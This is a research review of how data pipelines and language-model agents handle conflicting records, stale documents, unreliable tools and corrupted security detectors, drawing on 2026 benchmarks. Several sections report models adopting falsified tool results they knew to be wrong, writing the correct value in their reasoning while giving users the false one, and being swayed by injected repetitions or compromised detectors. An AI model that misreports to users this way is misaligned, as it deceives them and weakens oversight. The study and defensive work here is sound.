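Recency is often a fallback. *Register-based Census in Thailand* (2023) lists several ways to choose between government registers that disagree about a person: how recent the data is, whether the register belongs to the ministry responsible for that data, its quality and its completeness. The project used recency because it had no information about responsibility and the registers were similar in size and quality.

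Choosing the most recently modified record can be wrong because a modification date shows when somebody edited the record, not when the fact became true. If a clerk copies a customer's old address into HubSpot this morning, the old address will have the newest date.

Trusting the most recent record also favours whoever writes last, even if they have no authority over the matter. In a later experiment, the Eon team asked 19 models for the current status of a support ticket (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*). Zendesk recorded the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in two Slack channels saying it had been reopened. Sixteen models followed the messages, in 47 of 57 runs.

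The test nudged models toward trusting the chat messages, because the user had told the agent to check both channels for recent updates first. But a ticket's status is whatever Zendesk holds, and a chat message cannot change it. The messages could at most have been evidence that someone had reopened the ticket in Zendesk, and its history there showed no reopening. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the messages in all three of its runs, and in one it cited that history. Sadon and colleagues recommend that an agent follow the record the company relies on and tell the user about the conflict. This seems right for a ticket's status, but it would be less safe for a customer's phone number, where the chat message could easily be correct and the official record out of date.

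### Two correct records that seem to disagree

All these rules assume that at most one of the competing values is right, which is often false. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data, all collected in 2011. The sites gave more than one value for 70 percent of the items. Nearly half of those discrepancies came from ambiguity, 20 percent from outdated data, and 30 percent apparently from plain mistakes. The sites gave an average of 1.14 different values for a stock's previous closing price, but nearly seven for its price-to-earnings ratio, which depends on the period used for earnings. Flight times are also ambiguous. The researchers counted a flight as departed when it left the gate, so a site that reported the take-off time would show a later time without being wrong.

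Company databases can show different amounts for what appears to be the same deal without contradicting each other. Suppose Salesforce values a deal at $120,000 and HubSpot values it at $10,000. If the first figure is per year and the second is per month, they agree. A rule that favors one system would do no harm if the agent kept the unit with the number, but averaging the figures to get $65,000 would be meaningless. The amounts might also differ because only one includes a support contract, or because they come from two separate deals with the same customer.

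Mistaken identity is especially easy to overlook because software usually matches records before any conflict rule applies. If the software wrongly joins two people with similar names, their correct phone numbers look like a contradiction, and the survivorship rule discards one of them. In simulated mergers, Shaik and colleagues' matching method scored 0.918 out of 1 for companies and 0.885 for individual people, on a measure that penalises both false and missed matches.

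Differences in date are easier to handle if every record includes the period when it applies, as in the memory system for personal agents that *Time and Space* (2026) describes. If someone has two addresses for periods that don't overlap, the system leaves both unchanged as history. Two records conflict only if they can't both be true at the same moment, such as when one has a person accompanying a relative in one city and the other has them travelling to another. If both records are strong, the system asks the user. If one is weak, it demotes that record and marks the pair as unverified. It stores the user's decision as a new record with its own date and scope, so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

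An expired document can be the right one to use. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expired insurance policy may still cover a past incident. Suppose a policy covers accidents up to 30 June, and a new policy with different terms starts on 1 July. A customer has an accident on 12 June and claims on 5 July. The date of the accident decides which policy applies, so an agent that always prefers the current document applies the wrong terms.

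### How agents cope with old and corrected records

BizAgentBench builds such cases into 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent can use 601 business tools and 789 documents, which include both current and superseded rules. A run succeeds only if the agent achieves the customer's goal and breaks no applicable rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0 percent of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3 percent. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three of its attempts on only 40 percent of the tasks.

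These tasks also involve deadlines, approvals and limited funds, and the benchmark has no separate score for conflicting documents, but one comparison gives a rough idea of how much choosing the right documents matters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3 to 50.0 percent when the researchers gave it the documents that applied to each task, and to 70.0 percent when they instead gave it everything the customer knew at the start. For this model, then, finding the right rules was a smaller obstacle than getting the facts from the customer.

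The agent had trouble telling which documents applied. It opened about 20 per task, while the researchers' own solutions needed about five. In one task, it searched for how to match tax payments to the right periods, and the top result was about a different product that used similar terms.

*MMEnterprise-Bench*, by contrast, scores conflicts separately. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, simulated 30 workplace projects in which people correct figures and move deadlines while the old messages, pages and slides stay in place. A search program picks the 10 or 50 records that seem most relevant to a question, and the model answers from those. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of ten models overall, had these accuracies:

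| Type of question | With 10 records | With 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an explicitly stated fact | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Sources that give different versions | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| What a record showed at an earlier time | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| Recognising that the records give no answer | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The gap between the first row and the next two exaggerates how badly the model judges conflicts, because questions about conflicting sources require 2.2 records on average and those about earlier versions 2.9, compared with 1.3 for an explicitly stated fact. Across all answerable questions, the search found only 41 percent of the necessary evidence when it returned 10 records and 57 percent when it returned 50, so in many cases the model probably never received both versions. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse at recognising unanswerable questions when the search returned more records,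 identifying 87.4 percent of them with 10 records but only 74.7 percent with 50.

Some errors remained even when the evidence was available. In one project, a deadline moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00, and both times stayed in the conversation. A model gave the current deadline correctly, but gave it again when asked for the deadline before the change. An agent that always uses the newest value would make the same mistake.

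In another project, a revised memo corrected a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23. A page elsewhere still showed 32. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked for the number in the new row, it answered 34. Ranking the documents would not have prevented this error, because 34 and 23 are both correct and come from the same memo.

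## Contradictory documents: which source language models believe

Data engineers write rules for conflicting records in advance, but nobody can write a rule for every pair of documents an agent might read. If two web pages give different founding dates for a company and the agent hasn't been told which to trust, its answer depends on tendencies the model learned in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured those tendencies in 13 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. The models have 3 billion to 72 billion weights, so they are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026.

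### The ranking models apply by default

The test needed facts that no model could already know, so the researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset. They changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a profession, to something equally plausible, which produced 7,440 pairs of contradictory descriptions. They also invented the sources, which were newspapers and government offices in fictional places, social media accounts with random usernames, and private individuals with common American names.

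Each prompt contained two small tables about one entity, identical except for one detail, and asked which value was right, A or B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source on each table. They measured preference as the change in probability. If a model gives A 50 percent when the tables have no sources, and 65 percent when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a newspaper, its preference for the registry is 15 points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the values. They also presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

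All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

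This is a reasonable default, but as with most precedence rules, the right order depends on the question. Schuster and colleagues point to a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A designer also can't reliably find out a model's ranking by asking for it. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

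The models rarely declined to choose. In one version of the test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, this was the best answer because nothing favoured either value. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent, and only one gave it more than half.

### Repetition overturns the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media accounts in three different ways, and compared the results with an ordinary one-against-one conflict:

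| What supported the social media claim | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government when two accounts shared one table. A second account had little effect unless it came with a second copy of the text, though two accounts arguably deserve more weight than one. The second copy alone had almost as strong an effect, even though it adds no evidence. A table with no source usually beat one with a source if the unsourced table appeared twice.

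An attacker who wants to outweigh a government record may therefore only need to get a false claim into the model's context twice. Claims can also be repeated by accident, when a search returns several pages that copied the same press release. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* audits 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2 percent cited several web pages that traced back to a single original. The copying did no visible harm in these cases, but if the original had been false, it would have looked just as well supported.

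The researchers added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, on 1,500 contradictory pairs. When a table appeared twice, the copy had to give the same probabilities that the original model gave when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table against a government one by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government. When the repeated table came from a social media account, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training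 examples had included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source.

That result comes from one small model and exact copies, which ordinary software could delete. Reworded copies are harder to handle, because a filter that removes similar passages will also remove independent reports that happen to agree. An agent therefore has to work out where each page got its information. Some evidence suggests that small models can learn to do this. The Yuanbao researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights to grade search answers on several points, including whether the cited sources were independent and whether the answer dealt with any conflict. Its grades exactly matched the correct ones for 38.3 percent of 1,160 test answers before training and 83.9 percent afterwards.

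### Newer sources and sources marked as unreliable

Neither value was true in Schuster and colleagues' test, so the test could show which source models favour but not whether they favour the right one. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) used a test in which exactly one source was right. A model had to predict whether a risk score between 0 and 1 would be above 0.5 at a given minute. It was given a list of earlier readings and a written summary without numbers, which pointed to opposite answers. The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases for each kind of conflict.

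In the recency test, the two sources covered different periods and the newer one was always right. In one example, a patient's readings climb from 0.74 at 14:02 to 0.96 at 14:09, but a summary covering 14:26 to 14:33 describes a low level, so the right prediction for 14:34 is "low". In the reliability test, both sources covered the same minutes, but one was damaged. Either half the readings were missing, or the summary carried a note that it came from partly corrupted data.

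The models followed recency more consistently than reliability. The test had no cases like the expired insurance policy, where the older document is the right one, so it doesn't show that the models know when recency matters. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair. In one of the published examples, four of eight readings are missing and the other four lie between 0.15 and 0.36, while the summary describes a high level. The benchmark's correct answer is "high". But gaps in a record don't make the remaining entries false, so a careful person might well have trusted the four readings. Some of the models' apparent disregard for reliability probably comes from the use of missing readings as the warning that a source is unreliable.

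Two other biases were unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Qwen3 models favoured numbers, whereas Llama and Mistral models leaned towards text. Nearly all the models also gave more weight to whichever source came later in the prompt. An agent's designer often doesn't control the order in which tool results arrive, so the agent may resolve the same conflict differently depending on which query it ran last.

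The worst results came when Carletti and colleagues replaced one of the sources with a forecast. They told the models that an external tool had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong, and Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero when it came after the observations. Llama and Mistral models were much less affected. The forecasts implied a jump of about half the scale in one minute, in series that usually moved by less than 0.1, so the models had reason to doubt them, even though a forecasting tool may analyse the data better than a language model can.

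### The model's own memory as an extra source

A model's own memory can still compete with a search tool that an operator has designated as the authority on a question. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer test questions once from memory and once with tools. For GPT-4o, now an old model, the two answers differed on 14.1 percent of the questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2 percent of all questions, only the remembered one on 2.7 percent, and neither on 4.2 percent. Memory did better for Qwen-2.5 72B, where only the remembered answer was right on 11.6 percent of questions and only the tool-based one on 8.3 percent. A tool-based answer can be wrong even when the tool works perfectly, because the model may pick the wrong tool or send it the wrong inputs.

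*MemToC* separates the possible cases by controlling what the tool returns. It uses 542 factual questions with known answers and five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model first answers from memory, guessing if necessary. It then gets the same question with a tool result that the researchers have made either right or wrong. If memory and tool are both right, there is nothing to decide. In the other cases, the four models trained to follow instructions behaved as follows:

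| Memory | Tool result | Best response | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer | Kept it in 6.5 to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0 to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both and report the conflict | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4 to 86.0% |

The other rows show that the models follow the tool whether or not it is right. A test with only working tools would produce just the middle row and suggest that the models use tools well. Size made little difference in the one larger model tested, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which kept its right answer in 21 percent of cases.

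*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found the same tendency in agents that chose their own tool calls. Its 14 models include several released in 2026. The researchers first asked each question three times without a tool, and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right at least twice. They then let the agent use a tool and falsified the results with plausible errors. Averaged over the 14 models, the outcomes were:

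| Tool and task | Right without the tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, for factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model, for summarising documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution, for arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models knew, for example, that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading falsified search results. Stronger models did somewhat better, but on a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still gave up a right answer in 33.3 to 40.0 percent of cases. So the problem isn't confined to small models, although newer models than these now exist.

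Models can be more likely to accept false information because it comes from a tool. Across six of the models, agents adopted 40.2 percent of false calculations from the code executor, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. The models had no executor when the user supplied the output, so they may also have worked out more for themselves. For web search, the rate was about the same whether the false information came from the tool (75.4 percent) or the user (77.4 percent), and higher when it appeared in the prompt as retrieved context (82.7 percent). *MemToC* compares a tool's false answer with the same answer presented as a retrieved passage. When the model's memory was also wrong, presenting the answer as a passage reduced how often one Qwen model repeated it by 35 percentage points and one Llama model by 11, and made no clear difference for the other three models.

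### When an agent should override a tool

These figures are less alarming than they look, because both experiments falsified far more results than a working tool would get wrong. Suppose a model's memory is right 85 percent of the time on some kind of question, a tool is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right in 0.99 × 0.15 = 14.85 percent of cases, and only memory is right in 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.85 percent. When exactly one is right, the tool is therefore right about 17 times as often as memory. It would be sensible for an agent to always follow this tool, but that agent would score zero in the first row of the MemToC table.

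Under these assumptions, an agent should override a tool only if its own answer is more likely to be right than the tool's on that question. This can happen when the agent is unusually reliable on the question, as with a famous fact that never changes, or when the result shows that the tool has failed.

The models responded to both, but not enough. They adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly, where their memory is most likely to be out of date. But even for facts that never change, false results replaced more than half of the answers the models had known. When the search results gave an answer of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, adoption fell from 68.0 to 12.6 percent. In arithmetic, the models accepted 24.5 percent of results that were wrong by a factor of two or more, errors they should have caught with a rough estimate.

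A shop's refund agent will rarely have grounds to override its billing API, because the model doesn't know what the shop charged last Tuesday and could only guess. It should still object if the API returns a negative number of charges or a payment dated next year. A rule for when to doubt a source may be more useful here than one for how much to trust it.

Three general instructions helped a little. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* compares their effects on web search in six models:

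| Instruction | False results adopted | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% | 93.3% |

Comparing search results with memory prevented the most errors but made the agents doubt some correct results. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy, but the test limited how much it could help. The researchers falsified the results of every search, so a second search was not an independent check.

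The researchers altered every number the code executor printed, so an agent that asked it for 2 + 2 would have seen that something was wrong. Testing a tool on a question with a known answer takes little effort and works well when the tool is broken throughout, but it doesn't catch an attacker who changes only the answers that matter.

Labelling the search results had even less effect than the instructions. The researchers told the models to take reliability labels into account, but adoption of false results averaged 71.5 percent with a label of 0.10 and 73.7 percent with a label of 0.95. Naming Reuters or Reddit as the source made almost no difference. This fits Carletti and colleagues' finding that stated reliability has a weak influence, and here the warning was clear. A designer who knows that a tool is unreliable should probably restrict its use in software instead of relying on a label.

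Stronger measures against excessive trust in tools can make a model distrust correct tools too. In *MemToC*, asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge which source was more likely to be right made it keep its own right answers 32 percentage points more often but follow correct tools 9 points less often. It also became 54 points less likely to abstain after a tool returned an error message. Another prompt, which let it withhold an answer and report the disagreement, cut its use of correct tool results from 88 percent to 24 percent. Extra training on examples of the right choice made a Gemma model keep right answers 17.0 points more often and follow correct tools 5.6 points more often. The same training made a Mistral model keep right answers 41.8 points more often but follow correct tools 27.6 points less often. Testing only with false tool results would make the Mistral training look successful, because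 it would miss the drop in following correct tools.

### Noticing a conflict, reporting it and asking for help

An agent that doesn't know which source is right can still tell the user that the sources disagree, but these models hardly ever did. For *MemToC*, two people read 120 responses to false tool results and found none that acknowledged the disagreement. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted a false search result or calculation came with a warning, and one model gave most of those warnings.

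Models sometimes notice the conflict without telling the user. Two Qwen3 models write out their reasoning in full. In the arithmetic runs where they adopted a false result, that reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9 and 96.0 percent of the time, and contained the correct value 73.0 and 64.2 percent of the time. So in many runs, the model wrote down the correct value but gave the user the false one. An operator who can see such reasoning could have software search it for signs of a conflict and alert a person, but this would work only if the model kept writing its doubts down.

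Models do no better when documents contradict each other. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2025, on questions from Chinese companies. In 309 cases the retrieved documents conflicted, usually because the researchers had set up the conflict. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3 percent of the conflicts, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 26.9 percent and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5 percent. Another language model graded the written answers, so a model that noticed a conflict but didn't mention it was probably marked as missing it. In real use, answers ignore conflicts less often, partly because many searches turn up none. In the audit of Yuanbao, 12.5 percent of the answers ignored a conflict among the pages the assistant had found.

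Explicit instructions seem to help models report conflicts. Some of Miao and colleagues' prompts included instructions for handling missing, uncertain or conflicting evidence, and all 13 models recognised more conflicts in those cases. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, so those cases may also have been easier. Still, such instructions are easy to add.

Asking for help seems harder than noticing that help is needed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 cases in which an assistant's stored notes about a user conflict and can't resolve the conflict. In 227 of these, the conflict is between sources. In one, a written policy requires people to file insurance claims individually, while an unconfirmed verbal exception allows them to file in a batch. The user asks only which documents to gather for a claim. A good answer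 would suggest keeping all the evidence or getting the exception confirmed in writing.

The researchers tested five models, from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and graded five aspects of each answer from 0 to 4. Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information. In a sample of 60 cases without irrelevant notes, GPT-5.4 gave average grades of 3.36 for noticing the conflict and 1.74 for asking about it. Adding six irrelevant notes on related topics lowered the grade for asking to 1.54 but hardly changed the grade for noticing.

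Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as always trusting a certain kind of source or the most recent note, and found them inadequate. This result was almost inevitable, because no case in the test had a single right value and the grading rewarded answers that didn't commit to one. It is good evidence that a precedence rule can't supply missing information, but little evidence about cases where someone has a sound reason to rank the sources. As an alternative, the researchers had models decide what kind of response the evidence justified before writing a reply. A model could commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait, or suggest something the user could easily undo. All three models tested this way became better at matching their confidence to the evidence, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers also left out more relevant detail.

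Even a model that always asked about conflicts would need to see both sides. Agents that work with a user over many months rely on separate software to decide which parts of past conversations to store and retrieve. Yang and colleagues passed the same conflicts through four such programs. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7 percent of cases, and MemOS in only 46.2 percent. In the remaining cases, the model received only part of the conflict or none of it.

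## Security detectors that contradict one another

Companies are starting to use models to decide whether a network connection is an attack, because their security staff face large numbers of alerts, most of them false alarms. A model can compare two conflicting web pages with what it remembers, but it remembers nothing about a particular connection, so its answer depends entirely on how it combines its tools' outputs. Yuchen Zhang's *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, from October 2026, tests what models do when some of the tools are wrong and compares the models with fixed rules for combining the same outputs.

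### Four detectors, some of them corrupted

The test used a corrected release of traffic recorded on a laboratory network in 2017, which fixes labelling errors in the original. Each record contains 82 measurements of a flow, which is one connection between two computers. A flow is either benign or one of five kinds of attack, such as a port scan or a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines.

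Four detectors label every flow and attach a confidence level to each label. Two are machine-learning classifiers that are almost never wrong on this data. The third, a short decision tree that stands in for rule-based security software, has an accuracy of 0.993. The fourth has learned only what benign traffic looks like, so it can label a flow "anomalous" but can't identify the type of attack. Its accuracy is 0.813.

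Zhang replaced the outputs of one, two or three detectors, labelling attacks as "benign" and benign flows as a randomly chosen attack. All the corrupted detectors gave the same wrong label, as in a common-cause failure, which is the hardest case for a vote.

In the main test, the corrupted detectors reported the confidence they normally have when they are right, so confidence could not be used to identify them. The corruption either stayed with the same detectors for a whole block of flows, as it would if someone had taken them over, or affected different detectors from flow to flow, as a passing fault would.

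A rule or a language model then had to either name the kind of traffic or abstain, leaving the flow to a human analyst. Abstaining counted as an error. The two main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### Voting

The majority vote gives each detector one vote, splits a vote for "anomalous" evenly among the five attacks, and breaks ties at random. Corrupting one of the four detectors lowered the vote's accuracy from 1.00 to about 0.71, even though the other three still worked. The weak anomaly detector probably explains the drop. When it misses a DDoS attack, it and the corrupted detector vote "benign", the other two vote "DDoS", and the tie is broken at random.

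A confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to a detector that reports 0.99 confidence than to one that reports 0.6. With one corrupted detector, the vote classified 99 percent of flows correctly, presumably because the anomaly detector reports lower confidence and so loses those ties. But whoever controls a detector also controls the confidence it reports, and with two corrupted detectors, accuracy fell to about 45 percent.

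Weighting each detector by its past accuracy, using the log-odds weights suited to independent sources, did slightly better. It scored 0.98 with one corrupted detector, about 0.54 with two and 0.07 with three. A detector that someone has taken over still counts as much as before under this rule, because its weight is based on its accuracy when it was working.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

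Dawid-Skene estimation, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, tries to solve that problem by estimating each source's reliability from the current answers, without knowing which are right. Suppose detectors A, B and C label the same 20 flows as "attack" or "benign", and the two labels are equally likely at the start. All three agree on 12 flows. C disagrees with the other two on six, A on one, and B on one.

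1. Treat the majority's answer as the truth for now. A and B are then right on 19 of 20 flows and C on 14, so their accuracies are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is. On the flow where A disagrees with B and C, A and B cancel out because they are equally accurate, which leaves C's odds of 7 to 3. The answer that B and C gave therefore has a probability of 0.70.
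3. Recalculate the accuracies from these probabilities. A now gets credit for 0.3 of that flow instead of none, and C gets credit for 0.7 of it instead of all. C's accuracy falls to 0.67.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. Here they settle at about 0.95 for A and B and 0.67 for C.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported label, so it can show, for example, that a detector often mistakes one attack for another. Zhang's version starts from each detector's record on labelled data and updates it with each new batch of traffic.

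This worked perfectly when one detector stayed corrupted, because that detector kept contradicting the other three and lost its influence. When the fault moved from one detector to another, no detector built up a bad record, and accuracy was 0.87.

The method can fail completely when two detectors are corrupted in the same way. Suppose an attacker makes A and C give the same wrong label on 18 of the 20 flows, while B is always right. The first step gives A and C an accuracy of 1.00 and B an accuracy of 0.10. Repeating the steps can't correct this, because the method uses only the pattern of agreement. It treats B as usually wrong, so B's disagreement counts as evidence for the wrong label. In the experiment, Dawid-Skene estimation rated two persistently corrupted detectors as almost perfectly reliable, and its accuracy fell to 0.45, even though conditions were favourable because each batch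 of traffic lined up exactly with a period of corruption.

### Testing the candidates against raw data

All these rules use only what the detectors report. Zhang added an independent check that uses the 82 measurements directly and compares each flow with up to 20,000 known examples of each kind of traffic. To test the label "DDoS", it divides the flow's distance from the nearest known example of any other kind by its distance from the nearest known DDoS flow. A score above 1 supports the label. If the nearest benign flow is at distance 6, the nearest DDoS flow is at distance 2 and all other kinds are further away, the score for "DDoS" is 6/2 = 3 and the score for "benign" is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Corrupting a detector's output doesn't change the score, because the measurements stay the same.

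The checked rule starts with a vote that gives all four detectors equal weight and ignores their confidence. It accepts the result if at most one detector disagrees and the check supports the winner. Otherwise it chooses whichever of the two leading labels has the higher score, or abstains if neither score is above 1. In another version, a language model makes this last decision after reading the detectors' outputs and the check's result in plain words. The model was needed for only 0.7 percent of flows when nothing was corrupted, 54 percent when one detector was corrupted, and all of them when two or more were.

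These were the accuracies, where 1.00 means that every flow was right:

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.00 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Dawid-Skene estimation | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.45–0.84 | 0.00 |
| Language models without the check | 0.97–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 | 0.16–0.42 | 0.00–0.13 |
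| Accuracy-weighted vote with the check as a fifth voter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Checked rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Language models with the check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.84–0.88 |

The ranges cover both patterns of corruption and, for language models, both models. The models without the check also had two prompts, one with an instruction to reason step by step.

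The check alone was right on every flow in every column, so following it and ignoring the detectors would have scored 1.00 throughout. The checked rule's impressive results in the table are therefore little help in deciding how to combine a check with other sources.

With three corrupted detectors, the checked rule does worse than the check alone because it considers only two labels. Suppose the anomaly detector is the only one still working. It may indicate an attack, but its vote is split five ways, so the right attack is usually not among the two leading labels. If each set of three detectors is equally likely to be corrupted, this should happen on 1/4 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/6 of flows, close to the observed error rate of 17 to 20 percent. The rule abstained on these flows and never adopted a corrupted label.

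### Why one confident detector made the models abstain

Zhang tested whether models believe a wrong detector more when it is confident by corrupting one detector and varying only its reported confidence. The models adopted its label on at most 9 percent of flows at any confidence level, but they abstained more often as the confidence rose. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1 percent of flows when the detector reported 0.5 and on 13 percent when it reported 0.99. When the corrupted detector reported its usual confidence, which was nearly total, the model abstained on 25 to 34 percent. A version of the model with twice as many weights abstained on 29 to 48 percent.

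The models' written explanations suggest that they were counting detectors. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94 percent of the explanations mentioned a conflict between tools, even when three of the four agreed. When they adopted a corrupted label, 95 percent mentioned how many tools agreed on it. A single dissenting detector would be outvoted in such a count, but if it is confident, the models seem to treat the conflict as too serious to settle. A model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, but the accuracies are consistent with counting. With two corrupted detectors, the models that simply read the evidence abstained on at least half of the flows. With three, they adopted the corrupted label on 39 to 52 percent of them.

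Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from about 0.52 to 0.87 when one detector was corrupted, but it made both models adopt the corrupted label more often when three were.

An attacker who controls one detector therefore can't easily get such a model to pass an attack as benign, but can flood the analysts with pointless cases. The models can also flood them without an attacker. The three detectors that name specific attacks disagreed on 0.67 percent of normal test flows, and Zhang gave 300 of these disagreements to the models and the rules. The accuracy-weighted vote, Dawid-Skene estimation and the checked rule were each right at least 99 percent of the time. Llama was right on 37 percent of the flows and abstained on 63 percent. It made almost no mistakes, so a designer who looked only at wrong answers would think it was excellent. On this network, a model like that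 would send analysts about 2,400 flows a day that a simple rule could have settled.

Giving Llama the check helped but didn't eliminate the problem. The system sent Llama 158 of the 300 disagreements, and Llama abstained on 85, calling the check "inconclusive". Qwen handled the disagreements almost perfectly.

### Weights and summaries that carried the corruption forward

Zhang's first version of the checked rule was more elaborate and worked less well. It used Dawid-Skene estimation and log-odds weights to choose the two labels for the check to test. With two detectors persistently corrupted, the rule sent 58 percent of flows to the final comparison, but the weights favoured the corrupted pair so strongly that only 60 percent of those flows had the right label as a candidate. The rule abstained on the others, which were 23 percent of all flows, because neither candidate was right. With equal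 weights, the right label was a candidate 99.5 percent of the time, and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 1.00.

The weights did harm here because the rule used them to decide which labels to test. A designer with a good check should probably run it on every label that any source proposes, especially since testing one more label takes very little extra work.

In a trial run, Zhang also showed the models a summary that gave the probability of each label, calculated from the detectors' outputs. When three of the four detectors were corrupted, the models followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow. The summary added no evidence, since it came from the same four outputs, but it looked like a single confident source. Repeated text has a similar effect on models that compare documents, but the repetition is harder to spot here because it arrives as a new number. An agent's designer might easily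 add such a summary to help the agent.

The models also misread the check. In the first version, they adopted the corrupted label on 307 flows that had reached them. The check favoured the right label every time, but 88 percent of the models' explanations cited it in support of the wrong one. Zhang then rewrote the prompt to state the result in words, such as that the check supports "DoS", and made the model repeat the supported label before answering. Qwen's accuracy rose to 1.00 in every condition and Llama's to at least 0.94. Zhang changed the prompt in response to failures in the test data, so it needs testing on new data, but stating a check's result in words takes little effort and seems sensible. The fixed rule didn't need this change because it compares the two numbers directly.

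### When the check makes mistakes too

To test a less reliable check, Zhang mislabeled 5 to 30 percent of the check's known examples, which lowered its accuracy to between 0.90 and 0.59. There were two reasonable ways to use this check. The checked rule and the checked models use it as a tester, which can overrule the detectors however many of them agree. The alternative is to count it as a fifth voter, which the detectors can outvote.

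With at most one corrupted detector, the voter was better, with an accuracy of 0.98 or higher. The tester was about as accurate as the faulty check, even when all four detectors were right. With two corrupted detectors, the tester was better at every level of noise. With three, language models that used the check as a tester had an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.52, compared with 0.27 to 0.07 for the voter.

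So the choice depends on how often most of the sources will fail together. With the mildest noise, where the check is right 90 percent of the time, using it as a tester lowers accuracy by about 0.08 when the detectors work and raises it by about 0.54 when three are corrupted. If those were the only two situations, the tester would be worth using only if three detectors were corrupted on more than about 13 percent of flows (0.08/0.62). That rate would be extremely high for ordinary faults, but an attacker who has taken over the software that all the detectors run on could exceed it.

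The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. On flows where the check was wrong, the checked rule abstained about nine times out of ten, which takes up some of an analyst's time. Qwen almost always adopted the check's wrong answer. The vote got about half of these flows right.
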